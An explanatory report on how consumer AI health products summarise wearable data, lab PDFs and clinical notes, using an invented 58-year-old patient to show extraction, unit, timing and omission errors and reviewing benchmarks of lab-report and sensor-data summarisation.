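# Safety of AI-generated health summaries that combine wearable data, lab reports and clinical notes

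## What these summaries are made from and who uses them

A multimodal health summary is generated by a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, from two or more kinds of health data about one person. The data usually include measurements from a watch or another wearable device, laboratory results, and clinicians' notes from visits. A user might ask how a new blood test compares with older ones, or what has changed since the last appointment.

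OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes health records as "scattered across portals, apps, wearables, PDFs, and medical notes", and gathering them by hand is slow. Software collects the records, extracts values and statements from them, condenses long series of measurements, combines the findings on one timeline, and writes the result as prose. A mistake at any step carries into the later ones, and the prose reads just as smoothly when the numbers are wrong.

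### Tools for patients and tools for clinicians

Who reads the summary first depends on the product. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu) describes chatbots that patients choose for themselves and typically use before any professional has reviewed the output. AI tied to a hospital's electronic records generally operates under the hospital's governance and as part of clinicians' routine work. The best-known products of 2026 are patient-facing.

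OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waitlist on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside its chatbot. Early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so the company rebuilt the feature to work in any conversation. It began releasing the new version to US adults, including those on the free plan, on 23 July. Android users got it in November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, listed the feature for US users of the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans on the web, iOS, Android and desktop.

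In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before it used connected records, and OpenAI promised not to train models on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. By late November, the default had changed to "Allow low-risk actions", and OpenAI could train on such conversations if the user's general model-improvement setting allowed it. OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves. When a new record arrives or a trend appears in the wearable data, ChatGPT may now also send a health summary the user didn't ask for.

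Anthropic announced its version on 11 January, the date of Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). US subscribers could connect Claude to HealthEx, a service that fetches records from patient portals, and to Function Health, which helps people schedule and interpret lab tests. The Apple Health link followed in the week of 22 January, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* still described the health features as a beta for Pro and Max subscribers in the US. Anthropic's pages differ slightly on who can use the HealthEx link, since *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* mentions only Max.

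Microsoft followed on 12 March with a waitlist for Copilot Health. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) promised data from over 50 wearable devices and records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. By August, Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* described a preview for US adults with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription, available on the web, Windows and iPhone but not yet on Android.

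Google's Fitbit coach, built on the Gemini models, started with wearable data and entered public preview in October 2025 without linked medical records. *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* (Thng, 2026) announced on 17 March that US preview users could link their records from April. The Fitbit app has since become Google Health, and the coach left preview on 19 May as part of a subscription that Google priced at $9.99 a month. The coach is available globally, but it can use medical records only in the US. On 6 November, *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking* (McNeal, 2026) reported updates to both medical records and the coach. Apple may follow with an AI overhaul of its own Health app, planned for release later in the year. *I tried the new Apple Health app, and it's everything I wanted* (Snyder, 2026) describes a September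 developer beta of it.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google say that these products are not for diagnosis or treatment, and Anthropic tells users that Claude is not a medical device. The companies also invite people to ask what their lab results mean, and answering that question is hard to separate from diagnosis in practice.

OpenAI directs hospitals and doctors to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which support compliance with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, for providers, insurers and health technology companies, alongside its patient features. Its suggested uses include reviewing charts and drafting visit notes. Clinicians using these products can usually check a summary against the chart and recognize an odd value, but patients at home may have the same documents without being able to spot one.

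### How many people give their records to a chatbot

OpenAI reported in January that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and in July that more than 300 million did. These figures cover all health questions, many of which surely involve no personal records. Surveys come closer to measuring how many people use AI with their own records.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. Of these, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 41% of those users had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, into an AI tool. This is equivalent to 13% of all US adults. The 41% figure is based on 458 respondents and has a margin of error of plus or minus 6 percentage points. ChatGPT Health was then open only to a small group and Copilot Health did not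 exist, so most of these people had probably pasted text or uploaded files into an ordinary chat.

Lab results are a large part of the demand. In late June, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 51% of US adults use chatbots and that 39% of those users, or about 20% of all adults, use them for help understanding lab results. KFF's figure was 19%, for a slightly broader question that also covered other tests and diagnoses. The two results differ by only about one percentage point despite different samples and wordings, so an estimate of one adult in five looks fairly solid. KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from roughly 17% two years earlier.

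Neither KFF's question about uploads nor Pew's list of health uses mentions wearable data, so these polls can't show how many people receive a summary that combines data from a watch, lab reports and clinical notes. The number is presumably well below 13% of adults, though the July launch will have raised it.

In KFF's survey, 28% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Most of the rest probably got no further interpretation of their results after the chatbot's.

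### An invented patient

A small made-up record is enough to show where summaries go wrong. The patient is a 58-year-old woman whose record contains data from a watch, reports from two laboratories and notes from two clinicians.

| Source | Date | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lab PDF, first laboratory | January 2026 | Haemoglobin 128 g/L; glucose 5.6 mmol/L |
| Clinician's note | February 2026 | Ibuprofen stopped |
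| Watch | 90 days from 1 July 2026 | Mean resting heart rate 71 beats per minute on days 1 to 60 and 58 on days 61 to 90; daily steps fall from 7,800 to 5,100 |
| Clinician's note | 30 August 2026 (day 61) | Metoprolol 25 mg twice daily started for palpitations; a copied drug list still shows ibuprofen |
| Lab PDF, second laboratory | September 2026 | Haemoglobin 9.8 g/dL; ferritin 6 ng/mL; HbA1c 6.4%; glucose 104 mg/dL |

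Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, ferritin reflects the body's iron stores, and HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Metoprolol slows the heart. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that can cause bleeding in the stomach and gut.

The two laboratories use different units, which hides the most important change in the record. In the first laboratory's units, her haemoglobin fell by nearly a quarter, from 128 to 98 g/L, while her glucose hardly changed, from 5.6 to about 5.8 mmol/L. Together with a ferritin of 6, the haemoglobin result means she is anaemic and very short of iron, and a doctor would want to find the cause.

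### From record to text

The software first has to collect the records, and it can miss some without the user noticing. To use HealthEx with Claude, a patient proves her identity with a selfie and a government ID, then logs in to the portal of each provider she wants to include. HealthEx needs 10 to 30 minutes to fetch and prepare the records. Records from any provider she skips are left out. Microsoft acknowledges that HealthEx's large network does not include every US provider. Google warns that some connections expire after a day or a week, and new results then stop arriving until the user signs in again. If the 58-year-old woman's connection expired in early September, the software would have her normal January blood count and nothing later.

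The second step, extraction, depends on the form in which each record reaches the model. Connected hospital data is the easiest to extract. Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists separate tools for data such as lab results, medications, vital signs and conditions. Data requested this way can reach the model much like rows of a table, with the test name, value, unit and date already in separate fields.

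Lab PDFs are harder to process. Some contain machine-readable text that software can copy, though this can separate the column of values from the column of test names. Others are scans or photographs, so the model has to work out both the characters and the layout from an image. In either case, the extracted data must include each number's test name, unit, date and reference interval, which is the range that laboratory treats as usual.

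Google quickly expanded the ways users can add medical records to the Fitbit app. During the preview, Google's *Sync your medical records with the Fitbit app* listed three ways, all of which synced records from a provider or another app. By June, users could also upload a PDF, screenshot or photo through the coach, and the app would summarise the document and log the lab values it found. A logged value matters more than one mentioned in passing in a chat because later answers can build on it.

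Clinicians' notes reach the model as ordinary text, which suits a language model. But a note mixes what happened at the visit with history, plans and passages copied from earlier notes, often without marking which is which. For example, the ibuprofen on the August drug list looks exactly like a current prescription.

Wearable data has to be condensed before a model can use it. A watch that recorded heart rate once a minute would produce 129,600 readings in 90 days. The device or the phone turns these into wearable-derived measures, such as one resting heart rate per day, and other software may then turn the 90 daily values into an average, a weekly table or a plot. The model receives the statistics as text or the plot as an image, and may never receive the original readings. OpenAI also cautions that certain proprietary device scores do not transfer through Apple Health or its Android counterpart,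 Health Connect.

The reduction step can remove a finding even when its arithmetic is correct. The patient's mean resting heart rate over all 90 days is about 67 beats per minute. That average is not typical of either the first 60 days or the last 30, and it does not show the drop on day 61.

Combining the sources means putting them on one calendar. Day 61 on the watch is 30 August, the date of the metoprolol prescription, and a person or model has to match the two to see that the drug is an obvious candidate cause of the slower heart rate. According to Anthropic's HealthEx tutorial, Claude pulls only the records it needs for the question. This is good for privacy, but it can leave out relevant records. If the woman asks about her heart rate and the model requests her vital signs but not her medications, it won't see the prescription that might explain the change.

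In the last step, the model writes the summary, selecting what to mention, in what order, and how firmly to state it. It can also add information that no earlier step supplied.

### The main kinds of error

Xie and colleagues expect errors in the order of events and fabricated content when models interpret noisy or incomplete health data. They base this on research into hospital AI and language models generally, not on tests of these consumer products. A model summarizing the invented record could make both kinds of error and several others.

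An extraction error is a value, unit, date or test name copied wrongly from the source, such as a September haemoglobin of 9.8 g/L instead of 9.8 g/dL. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a statement about the patient that nothing in the record supports, such as a normal colonoscopy result when the record contains no colonoscopy. Omission means the summary leaves out a clinically important fact that is in the record. If a summary covered the patient's steps and heart rate but left out her ferritin, a reader who had not seen the lab report would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

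A temporal error puts a true fact at the wrong time, such as listing ibuprofen among her current drugs. OpenAI warned at the July launch that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. ChatGPT users can mark a drug as no longer current, but this changes only their ChatGPT profile, not the provider's record. Google does not currently let users edit medical records in its app and tells anyone who spots a mistake to contact the provider. That advice is reasonable when the provider made the mistake, but it helps less if software misread a photograph.

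A cross-modal link is a statement that uses one kind of data to interpret another, and a missing link is an important one that the summary leaves out. For example, a summary might report the patient's lower resting heart rate in one paragraph and her new metoprolol prescription in another without connecting them. An overconfident statement makes a claim more firmly than the data support. These two errors often occur together, as when a summary tells the patient that her resting heart rate has dropped by 13 beats per minute because she is getting fitter. The figure is correct, so someone who checked only the numbers would miss the problem.

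## Reading values from lab PDFs

The 13-beat drop in the patient's resting heart rate is a correct figure, but software can get figures from lab PDFs wrong. Her two reports use different units, which makes such errors easy to make.

### From page to row

A PDF exported from a laboratory's system usually has a text layer, which holds the characters and their positions on the page, so software can copy a value such as 9.8 without changing it. For a scan or phone photo, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the shapes into characters. Alternatively, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can transcribe the page image directly.

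Once the characters are recognised, software has to work out how they are laid out, for example that 9.8 is on the same line as "Haemoglobin" and under the heading "Result". This is hard because some lab reports print a previous result beside the current one, group tests under panel headings such as "Full blood count", or run two tables side by side. Photos add folds, shadows and tilt. *Citrus-V* (2025), which introduces a medical vision-language model, describes a pipeline that rotates and flattens each image before converting the report into a table of test names, results, reference intervals and units.

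Each row of the table then becomes a set of separate fields. Besides those four, software should keep any printed flag, such as H for high or L for low, and two items that often appear only in the page header: the specimen and the collection date. The specimen matters because blood glucose and urine glucose are different tests that can share a name. A header may give separate dates for drawing the blood, receiving it at the laboratory and issuing the report.

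Test names need matching too, because one laboratory may print "Hb" and another "Haemoglobin". The usual tool is LOINC, an international set of codes for laboratory tests and other observations. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, tested a system called LabBridge on 317 common test names from a Chinese hospital and 288 from an English-language emergency database. Across five language models, it chose the right code for 81% to 90% of names. The two graduate students who prepared the answer key agreed on only 63.4% of names. They disagreed mostly about specimen distinctions, such as serum versus plasma, and a senior physician settled the disputes. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from real ambiguity in the names.

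LOINC codes also depend on the kind of unit. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) lists one code for blood glucose by mass, as in mg/dL, and another for glucose by number of molecules, as in mmol/L. Software that groups results strictly by code would treat the patient's two glucose results as different tests and show no trend.

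### Choosing how to read the report

Structured data from the laboratory is the best source because no values have to be read from a page, but it often isn't available. *Bridging the data latency gap* describes 675 genomic test reports that had entered a hospital's record system as scans or PDFs, so the researchers needed OCR to recover a single score from each.

Structured lab data also contains errors. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson examined 6.34 billion numeric lab records from about 10 million US cancer patients. Only 73.1% had a unit that matched the study's lookup table, and 7.3% had no unit at all. Many of the mismatches were probably harmless, because valid results in convertible units also counted as mismatches. After software corrected the codes and units, 99.7% of records matched, but the researchers used the same lookup table to guide the corrections and to measure their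 success.

A text layer is the next best source. Its digits are usually exact and take almost no computation to copy. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review, notes that file parsing and OCR are cheaper than vision-language models and give coordinates for every character, while vision-language models make better use of layout. But a text layer can be damaged even when the page looks perfect on screen. In *ORCHID* (2026), a materials science project, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash answered the same 127 requests, and both models' errors clustered in passages where control characters had corrupted the text layer. Gemini Flash also lost minus signs in those passages.

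Copied text still has to go into the right fields, which a language model can do. *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026) compared a free prompt, whose loosely structured output had to be cleaned up by code, with a fixed schema that names every field in advance. When an eye report lacked a field, the model returned an empty value. Lab systems need the same option, because a model required to return a ferritin result for every report may make one up.

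Scanned PDFs can be read with OCR or a vision-language model. OCR mistakes are often obvious, such as "9.B" for 9.8. A vision-language model writes tidy output, so its mistakes are more likely to pass for real results. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of document-reading software, shows a page to which Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was not in the document. However, a model that processes the whole page is less likely to mix up the columns.

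Using both is sensible for a scan, and the price hardly matters for one patient. Doulcet and colleagues measured a cost of about 6.5 cents a page for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.4 cents for the cheapest parser in their top ten. For a million pages, a hospital would pay about $65,000 for Opus 5.5 or $4,000 for the parser, and that difference may well determine which one it uses.

### What the errors look like

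The table applies common extraction errors to the invented patient's record. Some rows use assumed details that the record does not specify, such as the printed reference intervals.

| Error | How it arises | What the summary might state |
|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | OCR misses a faint dot | HbA1c 64 |
| Dropped "less than" sign | The value field accepts only numbers | Ferritin 6, for a result printed as "<6" |
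| Shifted column | Software takes the interval column for the result column | Ferritin 13, the lower end of the printed interval |
| Value from the neighbouring test | Two rows slip by one line | Ferritin 6.4 ng/mL and HbA1c 6% |
| Wrong unit | The model reuses the unit from the January report | Glucose 104 mmol/L |
| Report date taken for collection date | The header gives both | An October blood test, for blood drawn in late September |
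| Another laboratory's interval | Software stores one interval per test | January haemoglobin of 128 is "very high" against 11.7 to 15.5 |

OCR sometimes drops decimal points. The *Orbscan IIz multimodal corneal topography dataset of anterior axial power maps* took its numbers from screenshots of an eye-measuring device, and OCR turned 47.1 into 471 and 3.62 into 362. Those errors are easy to spot, but the same error in the patient's HbA1c is harder to catch. Without its decimal point, her true 6.4%, just under the usual diabetes threshold of 6.5%, becomes 64. Laboratories in the UK and much of Europe report HbA1c in mmol/mol, where 64 is an ordinary diabetic result equal to about 8.0%.

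The swapped rows are even worse because both numbers are believable and close to the correct values. The swap does little harm in this patient, but with other numbers it could just as easily hide a serious result.

If software misses a "less than" sign when reading a lab PDF, the summary will present a limit as a measurement. In an HIV viral load test, "<20 copies/mL" means the laboratory found too little virus to count, and a summary that gives 20 might worry a patient whose treatment is working.

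Besides confusing the collection date with the report date, a model can mix up the day and month. If the second laboratory printed 03/09/2026 for 3 September, a model using the American month-first order would place the sample on 9 March. Her anaemia would then appear almost six months too early, before the watch data begins.

Reducto, a company that sells document-extraction software, advises keeping the reference interval printed on each report, because intervals for the same test can differ with the laboratory's method, instrument and reference population. Suppose the lower limit for haemoglobin is 120 g/L (12.0 g/dL) at the first laboratory and 11.7 g/dL at the second. A result of 11.8 g/dL would be low at the first and normal at the second. The patient's 9.8 g/dL is low at either, so the choice of interval matters mainly for borderline results.

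### Working the patient's two reports

Her January haemoglobin is 128 g/L, which is 12.8 g/dL because a decilitre is a tenth of a litre. Converting glucose takes one more step because mmol/L measures the number of molecules and mg/dL measures their mass. One millimole of glucose weighs about 180 mg, so 5.6 mmol/L is about 1,009 mg/L, or 101 mg/dL.

| Test | January, converted | September | Real change | Change if software ignores units |
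|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 12.8 g/dL | 9.8 g/dL | Down 3.0 g/dL, or 23% | 128 to 9.8, down 92% |
| Glucose | about 101 mg/dL | 104 mg/dL | Up about 3 mg/dL, or 3% | 5.6 to 104, nearly 19 times as high |

A system that ignored units would report a glucose emergency in a woman whose glucose has barely changed, and a fall in haemoglobin too large to survive. A patient who saw both might reasonably decide that the software was broken and dismiss the real anaemia along with the false results.

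The model might also treat 128 and 9.8 as inconsistent, ignore the January report and write only that haemoglobin is below the normal range. That is true, but it omits the fall of 3.0 g/dL in about eight months, which is much of why the result is urgent. Her ferritin and HbA1c have no January results for comparison, and the HbA1c needs cautious interpretation anyway because iron deficiency can distort it.

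*From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes three kinds of unit mistakes that models have made: using a value without converting it, converting it with the wrong factor or in the wrong direction, and misreading the unit label. Its example of the first is a creatinine of 134 µmol/L put straight into a formula that expects mg/dL, where the correct value is about 1.5. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) tested several older ChatGPT models with "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None asked for the unit, although 25 mg/dL is dangerously low and 25 mmol/L (about 450 mg/dL) is dangerously high.

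More recent work finds some of the same problems in smaller models. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 4 got 301 unit conversions wrong, about 30%, even after allowing for formatting problems. Of these answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Converting g/L to g/dL means dividing by 10, so an error like this could turn 128 g/L into 128 or 1.28 g/dL instead of 12.8. The test covered only a few kinds of conversion, and the larger models behind consumer products probably do better.

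*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) found that, once the formulas were right, the remaining errors in its sample were the model's invented conversions of its inputs and mistakes in scoring tables. A library of validated calculators correctly answered all 440 of the cases it covered. The paper also warns that results in mmol/L and dates in day/month order would create more ways for these errors to occur. The patient's January report gives results in mmol/L and may also use day/month dates.

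### How well models read real lab reports

Few tests use real scans of lab reports. Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *MedRepBench*. They collected 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports, including phone photos, screenshots and electronic documents. For the lab reports, they counted how often a model returned the correct test name, value, unit, reference interval and abnormal flag. They tested only publicly available models, so the results don't cover GPT, Gemini or Claude.

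The table gives the percentage of fields that two models got right. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored highest on values among the models given only the image. DeepSeek-V3 takes only text, so it worked from OCR output.

| Field | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image only | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image and OCR text | DeepSeek-V3, OCR text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test name | 90.1 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Value | 76.3 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| Unit | 79.3 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
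| Reference interval | 81.6 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Abnormal flag | 59.7 | 84.0 | 89.1 |

A row counted towards the 76.3% only if its test name matched, so about 10 points of the shortfall come from rows the model missed or named differently, not from misread numbers. In the rows that matched, roughly 85% of values were right, which is still far too low for a medical record. Among the failures, Shang and colleagues found misread small print, misaligned columns in nested tables and missed abnormal flags.

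OCR text helped every model, but the comparison probably favours OCR text because Shang and colleagues built their answer key from OCR output, which DeepSeek-R1 then sorted into fields. Human auditors checked 200 reports and agreed with more than 97% of the fields. The researchers also removed blurred, cropped and low-resolution images, some of which patients will upload.

*Citrus-V* includes a harder test, MedDocBench, built from images that Chinese patients uploaded during online consultations. The laboratory part has 100 reports to extract in full, 200 simple questions and 100 questions that require comparing results with their reference intervals. GPT-5 scored 69.1 out of 100 on full extraction, 78.6 on the simple questions and 56.8 on the comparisons. Doubao Seed 1.6, a Chinese commercial model, scored 80.0, 84.7 and 70.9. The larger Citrus-V model scored 90.0, 96.3 and 88.0, helped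 by training on data from the same pipeline as the test.

Two other models produced the reference answers for MedDocBench, which includes only reports on which they agreed. This excluded pages that neither model could read, so the hardest photos are missing here too. Neither MedRepBench's field scores nor MedDocBench's full-extraction scores cover the specimen or the collection date, so a model could do well on both and still put a result in the wrong month.

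GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models are likely to do better. The closest recent evidence is ParseBench-2, from November 2026, which covers 4,317 pages of general business and government documents rather than lab reports. On tables, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 and Gemini 4 argon scored 92.8. A parser sold by LlamaIndex, where Doulcet and colleagues work, scored highest at 94.6. These scores can't be converted into a percentage of wrong cells.

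Doulcet and colleagues also explain why older scores can look reassuring. Many metrics average the differences over a page, so one wrong digit in a long document barely changes the score, though in a blood report a single character may be all that matters. One of these metrics gave the same score, 98.6, to the page with the invented percentage table and to a correct version. Even their own scoring at first treated a change from 35 to 3.5 in some table cells as a minor rewording, and they had to revise it.

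Some studies measure agreement between models rather than accuracy. *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, reports an average similarity of 0.803 between the answers of different models. Two models that both misread 9.8 as 98 would score as very similar.

Page quality and layout greatly affect how accurately models read reports. *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports* found that ChatGPT extracted the summary figures from uniformly formatted, single-page eye reports with perfect accuracy. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 53 models on clean, digitally degraded and real-world versions of documents, including 200 medical pages. The table score for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fell from 70.6 on the clean medical pages to 59.4 on the real-world versions.

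Handwriting and stickers are even harder to read. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), the best models on real handwritten forms, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, had median accuracies of 78% and 76%. In *A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction* (2025), which used scans of transfusion reaction reports, the software read the barcode on the patient's sticker correctly in 89.75% of cases. A barcode error could link a correctly extracted haemoglobin value to the wrong patient.

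### Checking the extracted numbers

Ordinary code should do the unit conversions, because the factors are few and fixed and code applies them the same way every time. The software should keep the original value and unit next to the converted ones. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson attach a ledger to each record that lists every change, the reason for it and the earlier value, so that anyone can reverse a bad correction.

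A second check is whether the result falls within a plausible range, which is much wider than a reference interval because it is used to test whether a result could be real at all. For glucose, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson use 40 to 400 mg/dL. This catches a value of 5.6 labelled mg/dL and a value of 104 mmol/L, which would be about 1,870 mg/dL. The eye-device project used plausible ranges to restore lost decimal points, but only when the OCR output had no decimal point and the repaired number fell within range.

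Range checks miss the swapped ferritin and HbA1c, and they can reject true results. A glucose of 25 mmol/L is outside the 40 to 400 range, but a patient with that result needs help quickly, so software should show such a value to a person rather than delete it. Automatic repair carries a similar risk. When two corrections are both plausible, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's system picks the one closer to the median of known correct results. This works well across billions of records, but for a single patient it picks the more ordinary number when the unusual one may be what the test was meant to find.

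A second reading helps most when it uses a different method from the first. *ORCHID* relied on two models and a check against the page, since Claude Opus quoted the source word for word in 546 of 553 rows and Gemini Flash in only 306 of 388. Yet both models had trouble with the same damaged text. For a lab PDF with a text layer, one reading could use that layer and the other the page image, and any disagreement would go to a person. People do this quickly when they need only one number, and the two reviewers in *Bridging the data latency gap* spent two hours on the scores from their 675 reports.

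The last check is to link each number in the summary to its place on the page. *ORCHID* required a quoted passage for every value taken from running text, and for all 5,743 values the passage appeared word for word on the cited page and contained the number. This proves that the number is on the page, but not that the software interpreted it correctly, since the 6.4 in the swapped rows is on the page too.

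The link should therefore open the whole row, with its column headings, unit and collection date visible. Software still can't always find the right spot. The ten systems with the best overall results on ParseBench-2 scored between 70.1 and 88.6 out of 100 on its measure of linking content to its position. When the link works, a reader who doubts the ferritin result can open the September report and see in a few seconds that the number on that line is 6.

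## Turning wearable data into statements

A reader can check the patient's ferritin against one line of a lab report, but can't check the claim that her resting heart rate fell in the same way, because it was calculated from many daily values. The watch estimated each value from light reflected by the blood in her wrist. A person or a program then chose which days to compare, averaged the values for each period and subtracted one average from the other.

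### Five ways to give a model the data

A language model can receive 90 days of heart rates in five main forms.

| Form | What the model gets for this patient | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers as text | 90 dated resting heart rates | Every value and date | Nothing, but the model must do the arithmetic |
| Summary statistics | A mean, a minimum and a maximum | Exact figures for the whole period | The order of the days |
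| Chart | A line with a step at day 61 | Shape and timing | Exact values, and small changes on a wide axis |
| Code | The results of calculations it requests | Exact arithmetic on every value | Anything the code doesn't look at |
| Separate sensor model | A prediction or an encoded pattern | Detail that daily averages hide | A path back to the readings |

Summary statistics shorten the wearable record, but the choice of statistics determines which changes the model can detect. For example, the patient's mean, minimum and maximum would be the same if her 30 slow days had been scattered across the whole summer.

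A well-drawn chart shows the step at once. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) trains a small model to find anomalies in plots. It warns that zooming too far in or out can hide the anomaly, and that the model may then invent an explanation. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about heart traces rose from 31.0% to 44.2% when the plots' resolution increased from 25 to 100 dots per inch.

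When the model uses code, it writes a short program, other software runs the program, and the model reads the result. The arithmetic is correct, but the program may still use the wrong column or dates.

Sensor models process the detailed signal first, and a language model then works from their output. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained one called SensorFM on over a trillion minutes of data from five million people. Small add-on predictors turn its output into estimates of things like insulin resistance, which a language model can use in a health summary. Clinicians preferred these summaries to ones written from the wearable data alone. *LENS* (2025) compared a trained sensor encoder with the same data written out as text, using the same language model, and the encoder's summaries scored only slightly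 higher on clinical alignment (0.601 against 0.583). Predicted estimates are also harder to trace than direct readings. A patient can look up a heart rate of 58 in her watch's app, but nothing there would confirm or refute a prediction of insulin resistance.

### A test on dementia monitoring data

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether daily summaries mention that day's abnormal readings. It used TIHM-1.5, a public dataset covering 56 people with dementia who were monitored at home by sensors. The dataset contains 2,803 patient-days, each being one person's data for one day. The researchers held out 100 patient-days for the test and developed their prompts on the rest.

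Fixed rules defined the right answers, with no manual labelling. A reading counted as an abnormality if it fell outside these ranges:

- heart rate: 50 to 90 beats per minute
- systolic blood pressure: 90 to 140 mmHg
- diastolic blood pressure: 60 to 90 mmHg
- temperature: 35.0 to 37.5 °C

If the values stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes, that counted as a duration event. Each summary then received two kinds of score:

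Event recall = events that the summary mentions ÷ all events in that day's data

Coverage = kinds of measurement that the summary mentions ÷ kinds of measurement recorded that day

A mention counted towards recall only if the summary named the measurement and called it abnormal, as in "high blood pressure". A summary that reports one of four events has a recall of 25%, but it can still reach 100% coverage because coverage also counts measurements the summary calls normal.

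Shukla and colleagues compared three inputs: the day's readings as text, summary statistics with flags for abnormal values, and charts with the thresholds drawn in. They computed SummaC and AlignScore, two standard measures of whether a text agrees with its source, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each summary's clarity from 1 to 5.

| Input | Model | Abnormality recall (%) | Duration recall (%) | Coverage (%) | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
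|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0 | 46.4 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw text | Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0 | 41.4 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw text | Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 0 | 31.5 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw text | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1 | 0 | 15.6 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8 | 0 | 99.3 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3 | 40 | 94.2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
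| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1 | 20 | 56.6 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7 | 60 | 15.6 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Charts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

With raw text, the models reported between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormalities, while the chart pipeline reported 45.7%. Yet the chart summaries had the lowest AlignScore and the second-lowest SummaC, so someone choosing a system by these standard scores would have preferred raw text. Both scores check whether the source supports what the summary states, so leaving out a dangerous blood pressure does not count as an error. Llama 3 8B also received the same clarity rating, 4.00, when it missed every abnormality and when it found a third of them.

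Some summaries contained false statements. On one day a patient's systolic pressure was 177 mmHg, but the summary described blood pressure as "within normal limits". On another day, the pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still very high at 17:55, but the summary gave a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. The second summary mentions the right measurement and describes it as high, so it would presumably count as a success under the mention rule. Even the 45.7% figure may therefore overstate how well the chart pipeline performed.

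The comparison between inputs is much weaker than it looks in the table. Only the chart pipeline used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other models were small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The raw-text prompt gave no thresholds, so the model's cutoffs for abnormal readings could differ from the scorer's. The chart prompt listed the thresholds and dictated the phrases the scorer looked for, such as "Abnormally High". It also dealt with only one vital sign per image, so full coverage is unsurprising. Duration recall moves only in steps of 20 points, so the test may have contained as few as five sustained events. The table also leaves out false alarms, so a system that called every reading abnormal would have scored very well.

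The result about standard scores shows up within a single model, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The result about charts does depend on it, and newer work suggests the opposite.

### Newer comparisons

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4, the same data in every form. The benchmark has 4,084 ten-option multiple-choice questions about 200 real users, each with up to 500 days of daily measurements. The table shows the results.

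| Input | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Rows of text | 51.2 |
| Formatted table with added statistics | 51.9 |
| A chart for each measure, no numbers | 36.6 |
| Text and charts together | 51.0 |
| Rows of text, and Python to analyse them | 71.3 |

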